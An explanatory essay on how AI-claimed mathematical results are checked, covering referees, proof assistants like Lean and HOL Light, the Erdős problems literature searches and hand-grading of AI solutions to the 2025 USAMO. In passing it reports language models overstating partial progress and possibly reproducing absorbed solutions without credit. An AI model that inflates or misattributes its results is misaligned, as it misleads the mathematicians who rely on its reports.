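# Checking mathematical results claimed by AI: human graders, referees and proof assistants

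## What a check of an AI proof has to establish

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from statements its readers already accept and moves by logical steps to a new one. Anyone who accepts those statements and each step must accept the conclusion. Until recently, people wrote proofs and other people checked them. AI systems, mostly large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate new text on request), now write proofs too. They write proofs faster than experts can read them, and some of these proofs are too long for anyone to read.

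A written proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, meant for human readers. In journal papers, mathematicians skip routine steps on purpose because a proof with every detail would be too long for other mathematicians to take in, as *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) explains. The reader has to fill in the steps behind a phrase such as "it is easy to see that". A formal proof includes every step, in a language that lets a computer check each one. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) sets the standard that the check must follow every inference, however obvious it looks, back to the axioms, which are the statements that mathematicians assume without proof.

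### Right answers and right arguments

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. A marker who compares only final answers with a key cannot tell a lucky answer from one reached with understanding, so a model's score on a test with numerical answers is weak evidence about its ability to write proofs. Proof problems often have no final answer to compare, because the question already states the conclusion.

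Professional mathematicians make the pupil's kind of mistake too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof stood for more than a decade before Percy Heawood refuted it, according to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), which describes wrong proofs of true statements as too common to catalogue. The theorem is true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by a different method, using a computer to check a large number of cases (Thomas, *Welcome to the maths lab*, 2004). But in the 1880s nobody had good grounds for believing it, and anyone who used Kempe's method on another problem was relying on a faulty argument.

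### Who checks, and what they check for

A grader marks a solution to a problem that somebody has already solved, usually against a rubric that lists how many points each step earns. The grader knows that the statement is true and only has to decide whether the solution proves it.

A referee is an expert who reads a paper at a journal's request before the journal decides whether to publish it. Referees have no answer key. According to *Accepted proofs* (2023), they usually begin by judging whether the claim is true, new and interesting enough for the journal.

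A proof assistant is software that people, and now AI systems, use to write formal proofs and check them step by step. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the one mathematicians use most. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic.

None of these checks covers everything that a reader of an announcement would want to know. There are four separate questions:

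- Is the result new, or did someone prove it years ago in a paper that few people remember?
- Is the argument correct, at every step?
- Does the statement that the argument proves match the statement that its authors announced?
- Does anyone understand the proof well enough to explain it and use its ideas elsewhere?

A proof can be correct without being interesting, new, or a proof of the announced theorem. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, a theorem that is correct and of no interest. It is also not new. Suppose a company announces a proof that any two consecutive whole numbers add up to an odd number, but the theorem Lean accepted was 17 + 18 = 35. The argument is correct and the announced theorem is true, but the proof covers only one pair of numbers out of infinitely many. The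 mismatch is obvious in this example, but it is much easier to miss when a theorem's statement rests on a long chain of technical definitions.

Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters that people understand a proof. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with a line from the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and regard a flood of machine-written proofs as pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem earns belief through a social process, in which other mathematicians read, criticise and generalise it and absorb it into their own work. That process needs human attention, which is scarce. Thomas Hales, who has spent much of his career on formal proof, writes in *What mathematicians should know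 about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science. The disagreement is partly about what a proof is for. An engineer who needs a theorem to hold can do without knowing why it holds, while a mathematician who wants to attack the next problem usually cannot. DeMillo and Lipton's argument is a good reason to doubt that an unread proof has become part of shared knowledge, but a poor reason to doubt that a carefully checked theorem is true.

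### Why a reader's approval is only a proxy

An expert's approval of a written proof is evidence that the proof is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the expert checked it. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people about this, nearly all of them editors of mathematics journals, and collected about 100 technical reports by referees. Most papers get a single referee, who spends eight to ten hours on average, though some spend weeks. Referees rarely check every line. They look for the main structure of the argument, find where the difficulty must lie, and read those parts closely. They give less attention, or none, to parts that look plausible. One interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and then "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

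Referees also read a paper less closely when its author has a record of sound papers in the field than when the author is a recent graduate or an established mathematician working in an unfamiliar field. This is a sensible way to ration scarce time, as the editors argued, but it means that a referee's approval partly reflects the author's reputation.

Referees seldom find fatal errors. Much more often they find a gap, a step that the text does not justify well enough to follow. The author can usually fill it. Sometimes the attempt shows that the proof fails, and occasionally the referee cannot find an error but the author cannot convince the referee. Many of the mistakes that survive refereeing are discovered years later, when somebody tries to use the result. The editors knew this but still valued refereeing because it "adds a bit of certainty". A correct proof does not have to appear in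 a journal. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture only on a preprint server.

Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports on a search for counterexamples to statements in papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post work before refereeing, in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Of 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, and another 30% had an error with a simple repair. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the shares were about 1.5% and 16%. Gehrunger's colleagues say they now run drafts through an AI model before posting, which may explain the drop, though the later sample is small. Both sets of figures probably understate how many papers contain flawed proofs, because a search for counterexamples cannot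 detect a faulty proof of a true statement, such as Kempe's.

Approval becomes weaker evidence as proofs get longer, because the same ten hours cover a smaller share of the text. Fluent writing also weakens it. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees becomes suspicious when the write-up turns careless and the level of detail suddenly changes, since a human author who is unsure of a step often writes about it differently. A language model can write a false step as confidently as a true one, and then this warning sign is missing. The editors agreed that the author is responsible for a paper's correctness, because the author knows it far better than anyone else. If the person who submits a proof did not write it and cannot follow it, nobody knows it that well, and confidence in the proof depends much more on the referee's partial reading.

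### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians ran into these limits a quarter of a century ago, in work that did not involve AI. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no packing of equal balls fills more of space than the arrangement used to stack oranges in a pyramid, which fills a fraction π/√18, or about 74%.

Wu-Yi Hsiang had already announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1990, and reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* found difficulties in it. Hsiang submitted a revised version to another journal, which received the 93-page paper in November 1992 and published it by the end of 1993. Jeffrey Lagarias, who edited Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), calls this a rapid review for a paper so long and complex. Hales published explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's work in 1994.

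Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998. It consisted of 250 pages of conventional argument and more than three gigabytes of computer code and data. The written part reduced an infinite problem to a finite list of possible counterexamples, and the programs then ruled them out one at a time. The *Annals* assigned twelve referees to check it.

Most of the reviewing took place in a seminar at Eötvös University in Hungary, over three years. According to the foreword to the detailed version of the proof, which Hales and colleagues quote, the reviewers picked out specific assertions, checked them in detail and found them essentially correct in every case. They could not check every step reliably, because the proof rested on a large number of inequalities with little internal structure. They ended with "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of the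 proof approach". The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, said he was 99% certain.

The *Annals* had hoped to verify Hales's proof completely, but "We failed," Robert MacPherson, one of its editors, told a meeting at the Royal Society in 2004, as Thomas reports. To explain why, he borrowed a comparison that likens Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory. A reader notices when a novel's plot stops making sense, but can't tell a wrong number in a directory from a right one by looking at it.

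The *Annals* published an abridged version in 2005, and another journal published the detailed proof in 2006. Press reports had predicted that the *Annals* would print a note saying that the referees had been unable to verify parts of the paper. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, the published paper contains no such note, so a reader could not have told it from a fully certified one.

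By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project he announced in January 2003 to turn the whole proof, text and programs alike, into a formal one that would not depend on referees. It took an international team until 2014. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) puts the effort at about 20 work-years and the result at about 500,000 lines, most of it in the proof assistant HOL Light. The part of HOL Light that accepts or rejects a proof is only a few hundred lines long, according to the project's official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015). Experts can examine that much code far more thoroughly than twelve referees could examine three gigabytes.

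The team still had to make sure that the theorem in the computer was Kepler's. The formal statement represents a packing of balls of radius 1 by the set of their centres, any two of which are at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every such packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the number of centres by r³ gives the fraction of the sphere that the balls fill, apart from balls that stick out at the edge. That fraction is at most π/√18 + c/r, which approaches Kepler's bound of π/√18 as r grows. Hales and the team left the machinery for measuring volume out of the statement to make it as simple as possible.

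Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture turned up hundreds of small errors and one gap in the hardest part of the written argument that needed a substantial new proof. The conjecture still held, but Hales and colleagues do not claim to have verified the 1998 proof, because they formalized a heavily revised version of it. The formal proof was also split between two proof assistants. The team checked part of the computation in Isabelle, then translated the resulting statement by hand and assumed it in HOL Light. Hales calls that translation the weakest link in the project.

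### The change of scale

In the spring of 2025, experts were marking AI proofs by hand for olympiad problems, which are written for school students. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By Hales's account, AI had generated 13 million lines of Lean for it in 11 days. That is 26 times the length of the Kepler proof. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, the release that provoked DeMillo and Lipton. One referee, spending eight to ten hours on each manuscript, would need more than three years of full-time work to read them all. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November.

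## Is the result new? The Erdős problems of October 2025

Checking an AI proof can take weeks, so it makes sense to spend an hour first searching for an earlier publication of the theorem. Lean can't show whether a theorem is new, because it certifies old theorems too. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems, but other people had already published solutions to all ten.

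The problems came from a website, Erdős Problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. Each problem on the site has a number, a page for comments and a status. At the end of October 2025 the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open.

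### How "listed as open" became "unsolved"

On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found a published solution to problem 339, which Bloom's site listed as open. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had given the model a screenshot of the problem's page, and "it just told me there was a reference", he said to Scientific American. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from an academic post to work at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem the site listed as open.

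In a post, Sellke reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had all "been open for decades".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of one. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck apologised and agreed that GPT-5 had found only solutions already in the literature.

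Sellke accurately described the problems as "listed as open", meaning that a web page listed them that way. Weil changed the meaning by writing "previously unsolved", which implies that nobody had solved them. The verb "found" made the slip easier because it can mean locating an existing solution, though in mathematics it usually means working one out.

Some of the criticism was also exaggerated. GPT-5 had given Sawhney and Sellke references to other people's papers, but the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Sawhney and Sellke found the references generally accurate and noticed no invented ones, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

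### What the old papers contained

Problem 339 is about sums of whole numbers. A set of whole numbers is an additive basis of order r if every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most r members of the set, with repeats allowed. The squares are a basis of order 4, because every positive integer is a sum of at most four squares. Some integers need the repeats. For example, 7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, but it is not a sum of different squares. In 1980 Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether, for every basis of order r, the integers that are sums of exactly r different members make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the integers from 1 to N, once N is large enough.

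Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne (2003) solved the problem in a journal paper, *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*. The answer had been in print for 22 years when Weil called the problem unsolved.

People missed the paper even though its title contains "Erdos' conjectures" and visitors to the site had discussed problem 339 on its forum before GPT-5 found the paper. But the title also uses the term "restricted addition", which does not appear in the site's statement of the problem, and Scopus lists only eight later papers that cite the paper. Erdős and Graham had asked the question in a 100-page collection of problems that roughly 700 works cite, so following the citations forward would have taken a very long time.

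Problem 827 was one of those on which GPT-5 found partial progress, and it shows why finding an old paper is not enough. In 1975 Erdős asked about points in the plane with no three on a line and no four on a circle. Any three such points determine a circle. For each number k, is there a number n_k so large that, among any n_k of these points, there are always k whose triples all give circles of different radii? In 1978 he published a short argument that there is, with the bound

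n_k ≤ k + 2 · C(k−1, 2) · C(k−1, 3),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The argument takes a set G of points from the starting set whose triples all give circles of different radii, chosen so that no other point can be added without repeating a radius. Suppose G has fewer than k points. Adding any other point X produces two circles of the same radius. Erdős assumed that one of them passes through X and two points of G, while the other passes through three points of G. X would then lie on a circle through two points of G with a radius already present in G. There are only finitely many such circles, and each can contain only one more point, because no four points lie on a circle. This limits the number of points outside G, so a large enough starting set gives a contradiction.

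Erdős had overlooked the case where both circles pass through X. If A, B, C and D are points of G, the triangles ABX and CDX can have circles of equal radius even though no three points of G give that radius. Martínez and Roldán-Pensado (2014) pointed this out in *Points defining triangles with distinct circumradii* and repaired the proof. In the missing case, X lies on a curve defined by a polynomial equation of degree at most 6, and Bézout's theorem limits how many points two different curves of this kind can share. Their bound on n_k grows like k⁹, while the faulty one grew like k⁵. Erdős seems never to have noticed the gap, and he restated the result in 1985.

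Anyone who read only the 1978 paper would have reported a valid proof by the person who posed the question. Problem #827 on the site is also harder than the original question, because it requires the exact value of n_k. The repaired proof gives only an upper bound, so the problem belonged among those with partial progress.

### A poor announcement and a good search tool

Weil's claim was wrong, but Sawhney and Sellke's work was useful. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems that moved from open to solved on Bloom's site from January 2024 to August 2025, and some of those were also solved by old proofs that someone had rediscovered or verified. Sawhney and Sellke added ten more in about a week. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw literature search as a valuable use of AI in its own right. He and Bloom began to post unsuccessful searches on the problem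 pages as well. An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that no published solution exists, but it takes little effort, and other people can add to it.

According to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 more problems marked as solved after October, mostly by searching the literature. Knowing what others have already proved saves mathematicians wasted effort. Sawhney had spent time on problem 490 as a graduate student before he found a published solution in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", did not identify the problem.

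### How to look for an earlier proof

The problem came from Bloom's site, where "open" is a much lower bar than most readers of an announcement would imagine. Each open problem carries a disclaimer that its status reflects "the current belief of the owner of this website". In the site's FAQ, Bloom states that the database is not up to date and urges readers to do their own search. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, quotes a rule of thumb that "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a solution and failed to find it.

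Whether a problem has been solved is also partly a judgement. If someone proves a statement for all sufficiently large integers, only a finite computation remains, though it may be far too long to run. Bloom wrote in a forum thread, *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026), that whether this counts as solved is "somewhat of a matter of taste".

The next step is to search for the statement under other names and in other fields. Problem 515 concerns entire functions, a class of functions of a complex number. A 1984 paper settles it with a more general theorem about subharmonic functions and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The solution to problem 1043 is in a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. The 1961 paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, a standard index of mathematical papers,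 also overlooked it. Someone searching by keyword has to guess the words an unknown author chose, but a checker using a language model can enter the whole statement and ask for anything that implies it.

The search should also cover work published before the problem was posed. In 1947, decades before Erdős posed Problem 707, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to it.

It helps to ask an AI model about earlier work separately from asking it for a proof. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. After several faulty attempts, it gave them an elegant proof of a lower bound without naming a source. They later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper when asked, in a new conversation, simply whether it knew anything about the question.

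Someone then has to read the papers, because a citation can give the wrong source and misstate the theorem. In its solution to problem 652, DeepMind's system relied on a theorem that it attributed to a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir. Feng and colleagues could not find any such theorem. They found a similar one, with different exponents, in a 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians, and the argument still worked once they corrected the exponents.

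The last resource is other people, especially specialists who follow the problem and mathematicians who wrote the closest papers. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own before any human had. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto said he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

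### DeepMind's count

Barreto was later one of the co-authors of the DeepMind study, which is the most careful published account of how many apparent solutions survive such a search. For a week in December 2025, the team ran an agent called Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent checked its own answers first. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists, then quickly reduced the rest to 27 promising candidates, and specialists examined those closely. This is how Feng and colleagues finally classified the answers:

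| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems at the start | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that the team could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question that Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers with no known earlier solution | 4 |

The drop from 63 to 13 came from 50 cases in which Aletheia gave a valid answer to a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website had miscopied the problem, or Erdős had misstated it. More often, a technical term had two legitimate meanings and Aletheia, which had not received the site's list of conventions, picked the wrong one.

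The literature search then removed nine of the remaining 13. It was the longest and hardest step of the project, even compared with checking the proofs. At one point the team had nine solutions that looked new. That number fell as they searched further, showed the solutions privately to outside experts and released the paper. Every reduction came from clarifying the literature rather than from finding a mathematical mistake. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their count as an upper bound on the number of new solutions. They also think it plausible that people found all of these solutions years ago and never thought them worth publishing.

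The team's experts judged that none of the four remaining solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. The most interesting was the solution to problem 1051, which asks whether a certain infinite sum of fractions must be irrational when the integers in the denominators grow fast enough. Aletheia proved that it must, and mathematicians working with AI later generalized the result in a full paper.

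### What to call the outcome

An announcement that an AI "solved an open problem" can mean several different things. The categories below follow those of Feng and colleagues, with a few additions.

| Label | What the checker found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New solution | Nobody can find an earlier one | Problem 1051 |
| Partial solution | The proof settles one part of the question | Problem 1040: Aletheia answered the first of two questions and got the second wrong |
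| Direct consequence | The result follows at once from a published theorem | Problem 652 |
| Known result found | The AI located a published solution | Problem 339 |
| Known result rederived | The AI produced a proof, and people later found an earlier one | Problem 397: a variant had appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test |
| Misstated problem | The proof is correct, but the question as written was not the intended one | Problem 75: Erdős's own wording was flawed |

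The label "rederived" is the hardest to apply with confidence. Feng and colleagues read through Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not copied a solution, but the model might still have absorbed one during training. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". Human authors can also reproduce a half-remembered proof, though they have read far fewer papers than the model.

An AI can also find a new proof of a known theorem. In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports. The literature later turned out to already contain a solution that used a different argument.

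The solution to Problem 728, on when certain numbers divide others, had a better claim to being new. Barreto and Price obtained it from GPT-5.2 Pro in early January 2026, and nobody found an earlier one. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously" and called this a milestone, but noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed. Barreto agrees that the argument closely follows earlier work by Carl Pomerance. A fair announcement would say that the theorem was new but used a known method.

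### The record since then

Tao started a public page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems and sorts them by type. In some collaborations, AI proved a key step. In other cases, Tao notes, people wrote a difficult paper by mostly traditional means and used AI for code, references or pictures.

Lists of successes leave out failures because people who fail to solve a problem with an AI tool have little reason to announce it. Tao regards this as one of the largest biases in judging how often the tools succeed. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a database that also logs unsuccessful attempts, and in early 2026 the success rate it recorded was 1 to 2%. DeepMind's four new results from 700 problems come to about 0.6%.

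Later results also turned out to be smaller than announced. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine results were formal statements belonging to only seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. For the other three, it had settled only some of the parts, one reading of an ambiguous word, or a variant of the question.

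Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom considered important and difficult. A model had to produce a formal proof or disproof of each. With one attempt per problem and a budget of $300, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's total rose to five with further attempts and larger budgets, at a cost of more than $220,000 in computing. These five are better evidence of discovery than most earlier cases, because specialists had studied most of the 68 problems for decades, which made a forgotten solution much less likely. But Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a small adjustment of a known method can solve a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

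In January 2026 the Erdős problems site had 1,179 problems, of which 483 were solved. On October 17, 2026, it had 1,221, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were open, according to Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The totals include solutions by people without AI and old proofs found only recently, so the increase does not measure what AI has discovered.

### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a result on problem 90, the unit distance problem, that was new beyond reasonable doubt. The problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Points spaced one unit apart give n − 1 such pairs in a row and nearly 2n in a square grid. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample,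 using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

OpenAI published the proof together with a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, who had corrected the company seven months earlier. The nine commented on the proof's correctness and importance and wrote a streamlined version of it. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had written it, and that "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, called the construction intimidating.

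The case for novelty this time rested on how well studied the unit distance problem was, rather than on a database entry. Adamczewski and Bloom describe many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved as obscure and forgotten, with solutions that were simple variations on well-known techniques. They make an exception for the unit distance problem and two others, numbers 146 and 183, all of which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. If a disproof had already been in print, some of the people who wrote those papers would very probably have known.

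OpenAI released the companion paper with its own announcement, so the paper was not a journal's review. OpenAI has disclosed little about how many problems its model tried and failed to solve, so this one result doesn't show how often the model succeeds. But other mathematicians built on the proof and improved the result within weeks. A group of four, including Bloom, also used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

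## Grading olympiad proofs by hand: the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The only way to tell whether a proof is correct is to read it, even when a literature search shows that the theorem is old. Olympiads are the easiest place to see how people grade proofs, because the problem setters already know a solution.

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is an invitational contest in which high-school students write proofs for six problems. The 2025 contest took place on March 19 and 20 (Art of Problem Solving, *2025 USAMO*). For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the problems to language models within hours of their release, before any model could have trained on them, and asked experts to grade the answers.

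### How a rubric divides seven points

Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The USAMO does not release official solutions or rubrics, so Petrov and colleagues had their graders check solutions posted on the Art of Problem Solving forums, then used those solutions to write their own rubrics.

Problem 1 shows how a rubric works. Let k and d be positive integers. The task is to prove that, for every sufficiently large odd number n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n are greater than d. For example, 11³ = 1331 has the digits 2, 16 and 11 in base 22, because 1331 = 2 · 22² + 16 · 22 + 11.

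The base-2n digits of n^k are numbered from the right, starting at 0. The usual way to find digit i is to divide n^k by (2n)^i, round down, and take the remainder on division by 2n. The main idea of the proof is to take a remainder first, on division of n^k by (2n)^(i+1), then divide that remainder by (2n)^i and round down, which gives the same digit. For i < k, both n^k and (2n)^(i+1) are multiples of n^(i+1), so the remainder is also a multiple of n^(i+1). It can't be zero, because n^k is odd and (2n)^(i+1) is even. The remainder is therefore at least n^(i+1), and the digit is at least n/2^i, rounded down. Since n^k is less than (2n)^k, it has at most k digits, so i never exceeds k − 1. Every digit is therefore greater than d for every odd n above 2^(k−1) · (d + 1).

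The rubric divides this argument as follows:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Write down a formula for each digit | 1 |
| Take the remainder before dividing | 3 |
| Show that digit i is at least n/2^i, rounded down | 2 |
| Choose a large enough bound for n, and prove that n^k has at most k digits | 1 |

The step that needs an idea is worth the most points. A contestant who never proves that n^k has at most k digits loses the last point, even though the proof takes one line. The bound n/2^i gets weaker as i grows, so without a limit on the number of digits, no single threshold for n would work.

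Many rubrics also list deductions. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) give such a rubric for Problem 2, on the roots of polynomials, in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. It awards points for four steps, but caps the mark at 5 if the proof of the key lemma is flawed and at 3 if the solution stops after the second step. It deducts one point for a minor gap and gives no points for stating theorems without using them or for working through specific examples.

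A rubric based on one solution can be unfair to a contestant who found another. Ma and colleagues used an AI model to draft their rubrics, and the experts who reviewed the drafts complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution step by step. The graders therefore used each rubric as a reference and gave equal credit for valid proofs that took a different approach.

### Two graders and a hidden author

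Petrov and colleagues used four graders, all of whom had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the 2024 USAMO. Each then marked three of the six problems, so two people marked each solution independently, as at the IMO. The published scores are averages of the two marks.

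Ma and colleagues had graders discuss any pair of marks more than one point apart instead of averaging them. Averaging can hide a serious disagreement, since marks of 7 and 3 average to 5, which neither grader would defend. In the discussion, the two graders had to agree whether the solution was wrong (0), made partial progress (1 to 3), was nearly complete (4 to 6) or was fully correct (7). This takes longer than averaging, but it makes them settle whether a suspected gap in the proof is real.

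Graders should also not know who wrote a solution, because a famous name can make a doubtful step look better. Petrov and colleagues removed the models' names and preliminary reasoning, and converted every solution to the same format. All the solutions came from AI, so this could only hide which model had written each one. Even that is hard to hide from an experienced grader. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger study, reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry. No other model did this. Official contests don't always conceal authorship. The jury of the 2025 Putnam Competition, an American contest for undergraduates, knew it was marking AI solutions, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026).

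### The scores, version by version

News reports and later papers quote different results from *Proof or Bluff?* because its authors kept adding models. Every model tried each problem four times.

The first version, which appeared on March 27, 2025, covered six models: OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) reported at the time that none scored above 5%, which is 2.1 of the 42 points and less than a third of the marks for one problem.

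By the fourth version of their paper, dated April 30, Petrov and colleagues had added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 25%, or about 10.5 points. Every other model in that version still scored below 5%.

A later version for a conference workshop covered 11 models. A May update of DeepSeek's R1 came first with 12.6 points (30%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, OpenAI's o3 with 9.1 and its o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less. The top four earned most of their points on the two easiest problems, 1 and 4. The scores for the updated R1, o3 and o4-mini are somewhat weaker evidence than the original ones, because these models came out after the problems were public and the graders knew more about who had written the solutions.

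All of these scores are now out of date. By July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced models that solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The study is still worth reading for its method and its detailed record of how a convincing proof can be wrong.

Six problems were also too few to rank the models. A statistical test separated the top four from most of the others, but could not order the models within either group. *Beyond Benchmarks* likewise treats small proof contests as a way to track the field's progress, and advises against using them to compare models.

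### A wrong solution to Problem 5

Problem 5 asks for every positive integer k such that

(C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for all positive integers n. As before, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is all even k.

Odd values of k fail at n = 2, where the sum is 1 + 2^k + 1. If k is odd, 2^k leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the sum leaves remainder 1 and is not divisible by 3.

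Even values take more work. One proof uses induction, assuming the result for smaller values of n. Let p be a prime factor of n + 1, let p^e be the highest power of p that divides n + 1, and let m = (n + 1)/p. Write C(n, i) as the product of the fractions (n + 1 − j)/j for j from 1 to i. If p does not divide j, the fraction acts like −1 when taking remainders on division by p^e, because n + 1 is a multiple of p^e. The remaining fractions multiply to C(m − 1, r), where r is i/p rounded down. So C(n, i) has the same remainder as C(m − 1, r), up to sign, and raising to an even power removes the sign.

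Each value of r comes from exactly p values of i, so the whole sum has the same remainder as p times the corresponding sum for m − 1. By induction, m divides that smaller sum, so p^(e−1) does too, and p^e divides the whole sum. The same argument works for every prime factor of n + 1, so n + 1 divides the sum. The induction starts at n = 0, where the sum is 1.

DeepSeek's R1 concluded that k = 4 fails. It tested values of n up to 6 and found whole numbers, but for n = 7 it gave the sum of the fourth powers as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is 8 × 424,377. The solution fails at this arithmetic error, because R1 used the wrong total to rule out a value of k that belongs in the answer.

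A careful grader could spot this error without working out the sum, because the total must be even and R1's is odd. Choosing i things from 7 is the same as leaving out 7 − i, so the eight terms form four equal pairs. R1's four attempts at the problem earned no points.

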